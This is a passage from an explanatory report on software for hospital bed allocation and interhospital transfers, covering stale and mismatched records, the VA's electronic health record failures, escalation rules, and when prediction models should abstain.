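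These results are modelled from past data. The researchers measured overcrowding, because studies link it to worse outcomes, rather than deaths or complications among the patients who moved. In U of T Engineering's *How modelling informs tough ICU decisions during COVID-19*, Sarhangian explains that the tool recommends only how many patients to move from one hospital to another, and clinicians choose which ones. A recommendation to move four patients could therefore be impossible to follow if only two are fit to travel.

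Transport is another limit. *Optimal Hospital Capacity Management During Demand Surges* (2024) criticises earlier transfer models for often ignoring the constraints and costs of moving patients, and proposes planning transfers and extra capacity together. In *Dynamic Transfer Policies for Parallel Queues*, Chan, Park and Sarhangian (2024) include a fixed cost for organising any transfer and a variable cost that rises with distance and the number of patients. If the fixed cost is high, waiting to move several patients together is better than sending one every day.

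Some queueing models also become unreliable when wards are full. In *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization*, Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026) point out that standard formulas assume patients move between departments at fixed rates, but patients waiting for a place on a full ward block beds elsewhere. Their alternative gives each department in a hospital its own reinforcement-learning program, which can restrict incoming patients or speed up discharges by as much as 15%. In simulations built from past patient records, it greatly reduced delays compared with the fixed-rate approach. The cost function penalises premature discharge, but the system has not been tested on real patients, so it is not known whether the penalty is strong enough.

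None of these models use the phone call between doctors, where some of the most useful information about a transfer comes up. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could turn such calls into notes for the receiving team. They used recordings of 31 calls to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Tennessee, about patients with suspected severe heart attacks. One program transcribed the calls and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, summarised them. Two doctors in training then listened to each call and rated its summary.

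The average rating was 4.6 out of 5, but the raters often disagreed. Their scores matched exactly 62% of the time, but most scores were near the top of the scale, so many would match by chance. The average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.19 (0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement).

The individual mistakes are more informative than the average, because the "hallucination" score of 4.4 mixes harmless additions with dangerous ones. Several times, a summary listed a drug as given when the referring doctor had said only that it was ready or under consideration. If that drug were a blood thinner, the next doctor might not give a dose the patient needed. Two summaries put events in the wrong order, and seven included times that nobody had stated in the call. Raters also marked down some reasonable inferences, such as describing a patient as unstable when the caller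 had said he was pale and sweating.

Newer language models may make fewer of these errors, but the test left out the confusing and incomplete calls that would be hardest to summarize, because a cardiologist had checked that every recording contained the key clinical information. The study also had no human summaries for comparison, and no doctor used the notes to treat a patient. The researchers suggest including quotations from the transcript, so that the receiving doctor can check whether the caller said "we gave it" or "we have it ready".

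## Checking that records are current, complete and about the right patient

Forecasts, bed rankings and transfer scores all rely on a copy of the hospital's records, which is always at least slightly behind what is happening on the wards. A bed manager can walk past a bed and see whether it is occupied, but the software has only what staff have typed and other systems have sent. If a record is out of date, the software may recommend a bed that filled up half an hour ago. If a record lacks information the recommendation depends on, the software may recommend a shared bay for a patient who needs isolation. A record can also be current and complete but belong to the wrong patient. In all these cases, the recommendation on the screen usually looks the same as it would with good data.

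### Following one move from the ward to the screen

Suppose the 74-year-old woman with fever and diarrhoea is in a side room on a medical ward, and on her second day tests rule out an infection she could pass on. A nurse moves her to bed 12, in a shared bay on the same ward. The news reaches the bed manager like this:

| Time | What happens | What the bed manager's screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The nurse moves the patient | Side room occupied, bed 12 free |
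| 2:35 p.m. | The nurse enters the move, giving its time as 2:00 | No change |
| 2:37 p.m. | An ADT message reaches the bed tool | No change |
| 2:40 p.m. | The screen refreshes | Side room awaiting cleaning, bed 12 occupied |

For 40 minutes the tool could offer bed 12 to another patient. Meanwhile the side room stands empty, and uncleaned if the cleaners work from the same record, and the next patient who needs isolation waits in the emergency department.

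The move happened at 2:00, the nurse recorded it at 2:35, and the bed manager could see it at 2:40. The nurse's late entry accounts for 35 of the 40 minutes. Late entries are normal on a busy ward, and faster software does not prevent them.

Staff can also enter a move too early. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out that staff may record a ward transfer before or after the new ward starts caring for the patient. Their guide, *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, draws on their work at a Belgian university hospital. If the nurse enters the woman's move at 1:30 to save time, and a doctor then decides to keep her in isolation, the screen shows her side room as empty while she is still in it.

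ADT messages often pass through software that converts them and forwards them to the tool and other systems. If that software stops, messages pile up or disappear. This can be harder to notice than a full system outage because ADT messages are sent only when something changes, so an hour without them could mean that nobody moved or that the connection has failed. A test message sent every minute or so, whether or not anyone has moved, lets the tool distinguish a quiet ward from a broken connection.

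Messages can arrive in the wrong order, too. Suppose the woman leaves bed 12 for another hospital, but a fault causes the message about her departure to arrive before the message that put her in bed 12. If the tool accepts whichever message arrives last, it will show her in bed 12 after she has gone, and the bed will look occupied until somebody notices. It is safer to keep every message and rebuild the bed's history in the order the events happened.

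The display adds the last delay, which averages two and a half minutes if it refreshes every five minutes and is rarely the main problem. A frozen display is worse, because the morning's bed state still looks plausible in the afternoon. Some outputs also get older between calculations. An hourly discharge forecast like GE HealthCare's can be nearly an hour old even if every input arrived without delay.

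### How quickly a free bed goes out of date

How much a delay matters depends on how fast beds fill. As an illustration, suppose staff fill each free bed at a constant rate of 0.5 an hour, so that a free bed lasts two hours on average. In any one minute, the chance that somebody takes it is 0.5/60, or about 0.8%, and the chance that it stays free is about 99.2%. Multiplying this by itself for each minute that passes gives, very nearly, the formula

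*probability that the bed is still free = exp(−0.5t)*

where *t* is the age of the information in hours.

| Age of the information | Chance that a bed shown as free is still free |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 78% |
| 1 hour | 61% |
| 2 hours | 37% |
| 8 hours | 2% |

A bed record's age is the time since its information was last known to be true, not the time since the bed became free. A bed that has been empty since breakfast is still a safe recommendation at 5 p.m. if the tool's information is three minutes old, but if that information dates from breakfast, the bed has almost certainly been taken.

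In the example of the woman's move, the screen was 40 minutes behind. If it were always that far behind, only 72% of the beds it showed as free would still be free. Cutting the message and refresh delays from a total of five minutes to two and a half would raise that share to just 73%. If nurses instead entered moves within five minutes, the share would rise to 92%. A hospital should therefore measure each part of the delay before paying for a faster display.

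The formula can also be used to calculate how recent bed information must be. For at least a 90% chance that a recommended bed is free, the information can be no more than about 13 minutes old. On a quiet night when beds fill at a rate of 0.1 an hour, it can be up to 63 minutes old.

A hospital can use past records to estimate the rate at which staff fill free beds. If its beds stood free for a total of 400 hours last week and staff filled one 200 times, the rate was 0.5 an hour for each free bed. The rate will vary, because beds fill faster after the morning bed meeting and side rooms probably go sooner than beds in bays. The tool could also recommend the same bed to two people at once, unless it marks a bed as taken once somebody has accepted it.

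The calculation covers only beds that look free when they are not. The opposite error, where a bed still looks occupied after the patient has gone home, makes someone wait longer but does not send anyone to the wrong place.

### How late records arrive in practice

Two studies of emergency departments measured delays in other parts of the record. *A Patient-Centered Information System (myED) for Emergency Care Journeys* (Westphal, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2020) describes a website that showed patients, on their phones, which tests and consultations they were waiting for and roughly how long each would take. Like a bed allocation tool, it depended on live hospital records. The researchers first tried it for six months in the children's section of the emergency department at a 477-bed hospital.

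For 1,098 of 1,469 patients (75%), laboratory tests reached the hospital's databases only after completion. Many patients therefore could not see a test on the website while they were waiting for it. The website updated its time estimates every five minutes, but this did not help when a test had not yet been entered. Later, in the adult section, one man complained that the website still showed him waiting for his neurology consultation half an hour after it had happened.

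A bed forecast could have the same problem. For example, King and colleagues' London models use requests for a specialist's opinion. If these requests reached the database only after the specialist had seen the patient, a model would have less information during the hours when bed managers want a forecast.

Doctors' notes can take even longer to become available. Ye, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems*, built programs that looked for signs of flu in emergency department notes at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah. They tested the programs on about 420,000 visits between June 2010 and May 2011. To see how much delays mattered, they reran the tests using only the notes available on the day the patient arrived, then on the next day, and so on. The AUROCs below show how well each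 program separated flu patients from everyone else.

| | Pittsburgh | Intermountain |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a first note available the same day | 60% | 38% |
| Visits with a first note available by the next day | 81% | 94% |
| AUROC with same-day notes | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| AUROC with notes up to the next day | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC with complete notes | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The Intermountain program looked very good with complete notes but was much weaker on the day of arrival, when a bed manager has to decide whether the patient needs a side room. It was also supposed to distinguish flu from similar illnesses, but its same-day AUROC for this was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

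The study counted calendar days, so a note for a patient who arrived at 11 p.m. had to reach the record within an hour to count as "same day". This makes the delays look somewhat longer than they were. The data are about 16 years old, and notes may well reach the record sooner now. Pittsburgh had more notes than Intermountain on the first day but fewer by the second, so a hospital can't assume that its delays resemble those at the hospital where a vendor tested the product.

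### Why a model can do well on old records and fail on live ones

Developers usually train a model on records extracted months or years after the events. By then staff have finished their notes, corrected mistakes and coded the diagnoses. In the example of the woman's move, the nurse gave the time as 2:00, so the historical record has her in bed 12 at 2:10, when the live record still had her in the side room. A model trained on the historical record learns from information it won't have in live use.

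This is called a temporal leak, and Albu and colleagues give several examples. Coders usually assign diagnosis codes after the patient has gone home, so a model that uses the codes to predict length of stay relies on information that usually isn't available during the stay. Choosing patients by where they ended up causes a similar problem. If developers train a model on "cardiology patients", for example, they may include days those patients spent in the emergency department or intensive care, when nobody yet knew they would go to cardiology.

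Laboratory results can mislead developers in a less obvious way, because a single blood test can have five different timestamps: when the doctor ordered it, when the nurse was due to take the sample, when the nurse took it, when a preliminary result came back and when the laboratory confirmed the result. A positive result for bacteria is often available more than a day after the nurse took the sample. If developers date the result by the sample time, their model will use evidence of infection that the ward would not have had until a day later.

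Albu and colleagues recommend extracting both times, using the time information became available in the system for the model's inputs and the time an event happened for the outcome the model predicts. For a bed tool, this would mean training the model with the woman's move timed at 2:40 and judging it against what was true at 2:00.

Hospitals can't always tell from their data when information was recorded. Most record systems do not keep a full history of changes, and the time extracted for an item may be when it was last edited rather than when it was created. Some items have a date but no time. For these, Albu and colleagues suggest cautiously assuming that the information arrived at the end of the day or, for diagnosis codes, at the end of the admission.

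Anonymisation can also make it impossible to work out how full a ward was. Data engineers sometimes shift patients' dates to protect privacy, and if they shift each patient's dates by a different amount, the records no longer show who was on the ward at the same time. Developers can't calculate occupancy from a partial extract either, such as one that includes only patients on ventilators. Albu and colleagues advise calculating ward totals when extracting the data, and using the same database query for training and live use.

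Even accurately timed records go out of date when a hospital changes how it works. In the data used to build the myED website, a radiologist had interpreted every X-ray. After new guidelines allowed other doctors to read simple X-rays, the website showed patients as waiting for an X-ray interpretation when they were waiting for a doctor. The researchers had also aimed for waiting-time ranges that no more than 15% of patients would exceed, but the model underestimated 46 of 98 ultrasound waits (47%) in July 2018. After Westphal and colleagues retrained it, this fell to 17 of 76 (22%).

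Hospitals can find these problems through silent running, which means operating the tool on live data without showing its output to staff. The hospital saves every input as the tool received it, then compares it with the same field in the record a month later. If the infection field was blank for 30% of patients at the time of the recommendation but for only 2% a month later, accuracy figures based on the later records are too optimistic. Albu and colleagues focused mainly on predicting individual patients' outcomes and left out predictions about hospital resources, but a forecast of free beds depends on the same timestamps.

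### The right patient and the same meaning

Hospitals often have one main system that records names, dates of birth and admissions and passes them to separate systems for the emergency department, intensive care and the wards. Each system may use a different identification number for the same patient, so a bed tool that takes data from several of them has to match the numbers correctly.

Joining records can fail in two ways. The software may treat one patient as two people, leaving each record incomplete. The woman's infection result might then be in one record and her bed in the other, so the tool might not suggest a side room. The software may also combine two patients into one record, in which case she might get a bed suited to somebody else's oxygen needs. Albu and colleagues mention failed merges of duplicate records, and corrections to a patient's details that do not reach every system,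 as causes of disagreement. They say these problems should be rare but may be more common in older data.

They suggest checking that the date of birth is the same in both linked records. This takes little effort and catches many mistakes, but it will not distinguish newborn twins, who share a date of birth and a surname and may be in neighbouring cots. A bed tool can also check whether the records place a patient in two beds at once. If they place her in both the side room and bed 12, one of the entries is old or about someone else.

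Some admission records do not belong to a real patient. Hospitals create imaginary patients to test new software, and some create administrative admissions so that the laboratory can process samples taken from beds or equipment. Albu and colleagues consider these records mostly harmless when a prediction model is in live use, since staff can ignore a prediction about a patient who does not exist. They are more harmful in a bed allocation tool, because they can make an empty bed appear occupied.

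A tool used across hospitals, or even across wards, also has to handle different ways of recording the same fact. One ward may enter "CVC" and another "central venous catheter". A kidney ward may record dialysis catheters on its own form, where a search of the standard form will not find them. If developers overlook one of these variants, those patients will appear not to have a catheter. Intensive care and the ordinary wards may also use different units or pain scales.

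In the flu study, Intermountain's program depended on the section headings in Intermountain's notes. In Pittsburgh, where the headings were probably different, it found only 53% of the clinical findings it should have, and its AUROC fell to 0.87 from 0.93 at Intermountain. The Pittsburgh program generally applied its rules to the whole note, and when Ye and colleagues used it at Intermountain, its AUROC fell only from 0.95 to 0.94.

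When a transfer tool converts records from different hospitals into a common format, the worst error is probably turning a blank into a "no". Suppose one hospital records isolation as yes or no, while another lists the type of precaution and leaves the field empty if nobody has assessed the patient. If software converts the empty field to "no", the record will show that an unassessed patient does not need isolation. The common format needs separate values for "no", "not assessed" and "result awaited".

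### Lost orders and wrong medicine codes at US veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, has been replacing its EHR with one made by Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has documented two serious failures in how the new system passed on information. Neither involved AI or bed allocation, but an AI tool that took its data from these systems would have been working with the same gaps and errors.

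VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) describes how orders were lost at a medical centre in Spokane, Washington, which switched to the new system in October 2020. To order a scan or an appointment, a doctor had to choose a location from a list, which included locations that the software had not linked to that type of order. If the doctor chose one of these, the system accepted the order as normal but sent it to an "unknown queue" that the hospital's staff did not know about. The department that was supposed to do the work did not receive the order.

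By June 2021, more than 11,000 orders had gone there, 77% of them for imaging. The problem first came to light when patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported it four days after the switch, and the next day the vendor's staff found more than 2,000 lost orders.

VA's clinical reviewers assessed 1,286 events and found 149 cases of harm, rating two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatric follow-up order for a homeless man at risk of suicide went to the queue, so nobody scheduled his care. He later called a crisis line and went into hospital. The inspectors did not independently verify VA's data.

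VA's deputy secretary objected that human error was the main reason for unfilled orders and that the imaging requests should not have counted as unfilled. VA OIG replied that staff had to deal with every one of those requests, and that the old system would have warned the doctor and blocked them from signing an invalid order. OIG's second point is the stronger one, because people will sometimes choose the wrong item from a list, and a system that confirms the order anyway removes their chance to correct it.

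The vendor removed the unlinked locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. VA staff could list the queued orders themselves from March 2022. On the morning of 23 June 2022, the inspectors still found 522 orders in the queue, although the head of VA's records programme told them that day that it held 28 on average.

The other failure concerned medicines. VA gives every medicine an identification number, and hospitals on the new system send these numbers to a shared database. When a doctor at a hospital on the old system prescribes something, software checks the database for dangerous combinations and allergies. VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) found that a coding error had been attaching wrong numbers to some mail-order prescriptions since October 2020. Patients received the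 right medicines, and the information was correct inside the new system but became wrong on its way to the database.

Nobody noticed the error until more than two years later, when a doctor received a warning on 31 March 2023 about an interaction between two medicines that do not interact. The vendor corrected the code within a week but left the wrong numbers already in the database, which affected about 120,000 patients. About 67,000 of these patients had also received prescriptions at hospitals on the old system. In November 2023, VA's pharmacy council withdrew its request for corrected data because the last of the wrong entries would expire by April 2024.

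While investigating, staff found further errors, including missing allergies and discontinued medicines that appeared to be active. VA could not tell which patients these affected, so it treated about 250,000 as at risk. Inaccurate medication data affected the care of one patient with adrenal insufficiency, a hormone deficiency, who did not get a life-saving treatment when admitted to a hospital using the old system. VA asked doctors and pharmacists to make up for the failed software with manual checks that each took several steps. VA OIG doubted that they could keep doing these checks.

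The original testing had covered the transmission from the new system to the database, but not whether the information was still correct when a doctor used it. A hospital connecting a bed tool should therefore test the whole route, for example by moving a test patient on the ward system, confirming that the right bed changes on the bed manager's screen, and then deleting the test record.

The same report describes a badly labelled button in Columbus, Ohio. Nurses pressed "complete" to show that they had finished reviewing a patient's medicines, but the button ended the medicine orders. They unintentionally cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients. A button labelled "bed ready" could cause similar confusion if cleaners press it when the bed is clean, but the tool treats the bed as having a nurse available too.

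VA has since addressed much of this, at least formally. VA OIG's recommendation to evaluate the unknown queue was closed as implemented in February 2023. The other recommendation in that report, to review why the vendor had not told VA about the queue, was closed without being implemented. According to VA OIG, all nine recommendations on medicines had been closed as implemented by August 2025, including the one to correct the wrong data, which was closed in February 2025.

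VA resumed the rollout of its new electronic medical records system in April 2026 after a three-year pause (Military Times, *After three-year hiatus, VA to resume rollout of new electronic medical records*, 2026). The system reached 13 more sites during the year, according to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony from GAO, Congress's auditor. In MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026), the current deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, says VA now watches order queues more closely and transfers prescriptions with more than 99.9% accuracy when a site switches over. He also says there have been no critical patient safety issues since the 2026 launches.

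At 99.9% accuracy, a site transferring 200,000 prescriptions would still have 200 errors. The figure also describes the one-off copying of prescriptions at the switch, whereas the 2024 report was about errors in the continuing flow of data afterwards. *GAO Urges VA to Implement Remaining EHR Recommendations* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, VA had not yet set the performance measures GAO had recommended for the quality of transferred records. *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a former Oracle employee's allegation that she lost her job for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could put veterans at risk. Published data-quality measures would be more useful than either her allegation or the statement by Lawrence, the official in charge.

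### Checks to make before showing a recommendation

Every input should include the times when the event happened, when somebody recorded it and when it reached the tool. The tool should calculate the input's age from when the event happened. If a nurse measures blood pressure at 8 a.m. and enters it at noon, the reading is already four hours old when it reaches the tool. The screen should show the age of the oldest important input, because showing only the time of the last refresh can make old data seem current.

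How old a record can be before it is too out of date to use depends on the type of information. The limits below are invented to show the reasoning, and each hospital would have to set its own with its clinicians.

| Information | What makes it out of date | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Free bed | Another patient takes it | 10 minutes, then phone the ward |
| Nurses available | A new shift or sickness | The current shift |
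| Oxygen needs | The patient gets better or worse | 1 hour if unstable, 6 hours if stable |
| Infection status | A new result or new symptoms | Until either occurs |
| Expected discharge | The doctors' next ward round | The latest round |
| Date of birth | Nothing | None, but it must match across records |

At the fill rate used earlier, a bed recorded as free ten minutes ago, the limit for a free bed, has a 92% chance of still being free. For a regional transfer tool, the limit also has to allow for the journey. At the same rate, a bed that is free now at a hospital two hours away has only a 37% chance of being free when the patient arrives, unless the receiving hospital reserves it.

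Time limits cannot catch a message that never arrived, so staff also need to compare the tool's bed state with the ward. The nurse in charge could do this at each shift handover, when staff go through their patients anyway. The comparison should be bed by bed, because the number of patients can be correct when the beds are wrong, as it was when the woman moved within her ward. If staff compare 112 beds on four wards and find ten differences, the tool has about 9% of the beds wrong. Repeating the comparison at different times of day would show when errors build up. It should be quick, given what VA found about relying on long manual checks.

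Before using a patient's data, the tool should confirm that the identification number and date of birth agree in every system it takes data from, and that the patient is recorded in only one bed. If the records disagree, it should not proceed with the most likely match. Someone should also be responsible for checking, every day, the list of messages and orders that the software could not deliver or match. VA's unknown queue did so much damage partly because nobody at the hospital knew it existed.

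If a vital field is missing or too old, the tool should show no recommendation and name the field. For a bed suggestion, vital fields might include infection status, oxygen needs and, if the bays are single-sex, the patient's sex. The myED website was less strict. When a patient's wait exceeded the predicted range, it showed a general estimate such as "up to 15 minutes", which hospital staff preferred to showing that no estimate was available or telling patients to ask. A vague estimate is tolerable for a patient deciding whether to get a coffee, but a bed tool that fills a gap with a typical value may send a patient to an unsuitable bed.

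The right response to missing or old data also depends on the tool. A display can keep showing an old bed state if it is clearly marked as old. A forecast for a whole hospital can often do without one patient's blood test, though it should give a wider range if a ward's data are missing. Priority scores need the most care. If the software treats a missing oxygen reading as normal, a very sick patient can move down the list because nobody had time to enter the reading. Patients with missing essential fields should go on a separate list for a person to decide their priority, not at the bottom of the ranked list.

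However, strict rules can leave many patients without a recommendation. If a recommendation needs six fields and each is present and recent 95% of the time, all six will be available only about 74% of the time (assuming that the gaps are unrelated), so the tool will make no recommendation for about one patient in four. It would be better for the hospital to find out which field most often prevents a recommendation, and make that field easier for nurses to enter, than to loosen the limits until every patient gets one.

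## Choosing which recommendations go to a person

When a tool makes no recommendation because a field is missing, a person has to decide instead. The hospital also has to choose which of the tool's recommendations need a person's approval, because a record can pass every check and still lead to a bad placement. Escalation means sending a recommendation or a disputed case to someone with the authority to decide it. Escalating more cases can catch more errors, but it takes up staff time and keeps patients waiting.

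### Three ways to divide the work

In the strictest design, a person approves every recommendation before it takes effect. A hospital can instead have staff review only flagged cases and let the rest go ahead, or let the tool act on every recommendation and audit a sample afterwards. The choice should depend on how badly an error could hurt the patient and how quickly staff could undo it.

| Decision | What an error can do | How soon staff can undo it | Suitable design |
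|---|---|---|---|
| Number of beds to prepare | Leave a bed empty or a patient boarding longer | At the next request, perhaps an hour later | The tool acts and people audit |
| Ward bed, routine patient | Put her on the wrong specialty's ward and cause an extra move | Hours, once a better bed is free | People review flagged cases |
| Ward bed, possible infection or high oxygen needs | Expose a whole bay, or leave her without enough oxygen | Staff cannot undo an exposure | A person approves every one |
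| Intensive-care request | Leave a deteriorating patient on an ordinary ward | Possibly too late | A doctor approves every one |
| Transfer between hospitals | Send her somewhere that cannot treat her | Many hours and a second ambulance | A doctor at each hospital approves every one |

For intensive care, the choice also depends on whether a mistake would give a patient too much attention or too little. A tool could page the intensive-care doctor without anyone's approval, since a needless page takes a few minutes. But a doctor should make every decision to turn a patient down or lower her priority. US law already requires a doctor to certify certain transfers of unstable patients.

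Having a person approve every ward bed recommendation may be less safe than it looks, because people who see mostly good suggestions may start accepting them without enough checking. This tendency is called automation bias. A bed manager who spends ten minutes on each of 24 doubtful cases may catch more errors than one who clicks through 120.

### What should trigger a review

Missing and old data will probably produce the most flags. In the earlier example of six required fields, about 32 of every 120 recommendations would have at least one field missing or out of date. Most of these cases need a fact that a nurse can supply in a minute, such as the patient's current oxygen level. In testing medical language models, *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) scores asking for more information separately from handing the case to a clinician. Earlier tests counted both as declining to answer. A bed tool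 should make the same distinction by asking the ward first and escalating only if the ward cannot answer in time.

Disagreement between a score and a clinician is a useful trigger for human review, but a loose definition of disagreement would flag far too many cases. Clinicians often disagree even without software. In *Hospitalists as Triagists*, a survey of doctors at academic medical centres, 42% said they frequently disagreed with the calling clinician about how to manage a patient. A workable rule is to escalate only when the difference would change where the patient goes or how soon. Until someone resolves the disagreement, staff can treat the patient according to the more urgent opinion. The emergency doctors whom Stefanko and colleagues interviewed did much the same, usually accepting a transfer when they disagreed with the referring doctor.

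A patient who is getting worse quickly should not join a review queue. Staff should call a doctor as they would without the tool, and the tool should cancel any recommendation it based on the patient's earlier condition. The tool needs to respond to how fast a patient's condition is changing as well as how severe it is, because a patient whose oxygen requirement has gone from two litres a minute to six within an hour is more worrying than one who has needed six since yesterday.

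Simple rules work better than the model's confidence score for flagging unusual patients. The developers know which groups they left out of the training data, so if they trained the model only on adults, the software can flag every 15-year-old for review, whatever the score.

The last trigger for human review is a refused transfer. *Emergency Department Boarding, Inpatient Census, and Interhospital Transfer Acceptances* (Greenwood-Ericksen, Kamdar and colleagues, 2025) examined 26,020 transfer requests to the only academic medical centre in a very rural American state between January 2019 and May 2023. Before the pandemic, the centre accepted more than 70% of requests. The share fell to 33% in January 2022, when the wards were fullest, and then levelled off at about 40%. After adjustment for diagnosis and other factors, the odds of acceptance were about a third lower for requests from rural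 hospitals than for those from urban hospitals.

A refusal in these conditions may reflect the state of the wards more than the patient's need. Neurosurgeons interviewed for *Decision-making in interhospital transfer of traumatic brain injury patients* said that capacity had little effect when a patient clearly needed them, but that full units could make them more likely to leave a borderline patient at the referring hospital.

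Reviewing refusals need not take long. The hospital in the rural state received about 16 requests a day and declined about six, so spending ten minutes on each refusal would take about an hour a day. The reviews could also check whether staff follow the hospital's rules. Its stated policy was never to decline strokes, major trauma, obstetric cases or one type of severe heart attack, yet the odds of acceptance for stroke were only 1.65 times those for other diagnoses. The hospital must therefore have declined some patients recorded as having strokes, although the recorded category may have been broader than the one in the policy.

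### Letting the model abstain

Developers have studied low confidence more than any other trigger for human review. In selective prediction, a model withholds its answer when it is unsure. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces this idea back to 1957. For example, a model might estimate the chance that a patient can safely go to an ordinary ward. If the hospital sets a cut-off of 90%, the model recommends a ward when its estimate is 97% but leaves the decision to a doctor when it is 60%. Raising the cut-off sends more cases to people and should leave fewer errors among the model's remaining recommendations, provided that its wrong answers tend to be its less confident ones.

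That condition fails when records are out of date. Suppose the 74-year-old woman needs no extra oxygen at 8 a.m. and six litres a minute by noon, but nobody has entered the new reading. The model still uses the 8 a.m. value, so its confidence that a ward is safe is still 97%. Her case never reaches a doctor, and a cut-off of 95% would not change that.

Partial records cause similar trouble. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested a language model on medical questions with some of the information removed. The model abstained in only 13% of the cases where human reviewers thought it should, and the reviewers agreed with 71% of its abstentions. A newer model might do better, but a hospital would have to test that on records with fields removed.

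Models for other kinds of data have the same weakness. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemini dropped only modestly when researchers removed two-thirds of the video frames. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit fell to zero as the images were degraded. For the most overconfident models, withholding answers slightly reduced accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found the same pattern with several kinds of changed data, including a cancer-detection test that used data from a different hospital system. It recommends pairing abstention with a separate check for unfamiliar data.

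COMPOSER, a hospital model that predicts sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) up to four hours ahead, has such a check. It compares each patient's data with earlier examples and rejects cases that differ too much, whether because the patient is unusual or because somebody mistyped a value. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes its use at two emergency departments in San Diego, where in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 17% in relative terms after the launch. That fall cannot be attributed to the rejections in particular. The check would also miss the problem with the woman's 8 a.m. oxygen reading, because the value itself is normal. Only the timestamp could reveal the problem, so the hospital still needs its limits on the age of readings.

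A second model can review an abstention before it goes to a person. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a language model that reviews COMPOSER's uncertain cases for sepsis and conditions that resemble it, 19 in all. This could reduce the number of flags, but if both models use the same outdated record, the second may repeat the first's mistake.

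Abstaining also affects the people who use the tool. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians were randomised to see either all of an AI model's predictions or only those it did not withhold. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but clinicians missed more cases of disease, possibly because they took a missing prediction as reassurance. When a bed tool abstains, it should therefore display "needs review" and the reason, because staff could read a blank space as "no special needs".

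### How many cases to review

Suppose a tool makes 120 recommendations a day and six are wrong. One set of rules flags 24 recommendations for review and catches 80% of the errors. A broader set flags 60 and catches 95%. Each review takes ten minutes.

| | Flag 24 | Flag 60 | Review all 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time per day | 4 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Wrong recommendations among those reviewed | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6 |
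| Errors missed per day | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Errors missed if reviewers notice only 80% of those they see | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

With the narrower rules, staff spend 50 minutes for each error they catch. Going from 24 flags to 60 takes another six hours and catches 0.9 more errors, which is nearly seven hours per extra error. That could still be a good use of time if the extra errors involved sending patients to the wrong hospital, but it would be a poor one if they involved putting patients with kidney stones on a surgical ward.

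The last row of the table assumes that reviewers notice only 80% of the errors in the cases they check. They would then miss as many errors by reviewing all 120 cases as careful reviewers would by checking only the 24 best-chosen ones.

Reviews also delay patients. Imagine that all 120 recommendations arrive at random times over a 12-hour day and that one person handles the flagged cases in order. If *u* is the share of that person's time taken up by reviews, queueing theory gives the average wait before a ten-minute review starts:

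*wait in minutes = 10u / (2 × (1 − u))*

With 24 flags, *u* is one-third and the average wait is 2.5 minutes. With 60 flags, *u* is five-sixths and the wait is 25 minutes. The review itself takes another 10 minutes, so the average delay per flagged patient is 12.5 minutes in the first case and 35 in the second. The total daily delay for flagged patients rises from 5 hours to 35.

This delay can outweigh the benefit of review. Suppose a wrong recommendation delays a patient by three hours before it is corrected. When 24 cases are flagged, 20% are wrong, so a perfect review saves an average of 36 minutes per case and adds 12.5. When 60 are flagged, 9.5% are wrong, so a perfect review saves about 17 minutes and adds 35. Reviewing more cases can therefore leave the average flagged patient waiting longer than if nobody had checked, although this calculation counts only lost time, and some errors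 do far more harm than a three-hour delay.

For an urgent patient, the delay reduces the time available for treatment. The Ontario Ministry of Health's *Ontario Life or Limb Policy (2025)* covers critical illness in which treatment within four hours can reduce the threat to a person's life, limb or organ. A 35-minute delay would take up 15% of that time. If the few urgent cases went to the front of the queue, their average wait would fall from 25 minutes to about four, the time the reviewer needs to finish the current case. Staff could also book the ambulance and copy the scans during the review.

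The catch rates of 80% and 95% are assumptions, and a hospital can check its own only by reviewing recommendations that the rules did not flag. Under the narrower rules, the 96 recommendations left unflagged each day contain 1.2 errors. Auditing ten of them would take 100 minutes a day and find about one missed error a week, so a reliable estimate would take months.

### How hospitalists triage transfer requests

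Ten minutes may be enough to check a ward bed, but transfers take longer. Hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care) at Oregon Health & Science University used to answer transfer calls while also seeing patients and teaching. Some took more than ten requests a day and spent four or five hours on the phone, according to *How hospitalists can better manage transfers* in Today's Hospitalist. At about 25 minutes each, reviewing 24 cases would take ten hours, compared with four hours at ten minutes each. Ward admissions can be slow too. *The Hospitalist Triage Role for Reducing Admission Delays* (2023) describes a pilot in which an average of 40 minutes passed between the emergency department's request and the admission order, and about a quarter of cases did not end in admission to the medical service.

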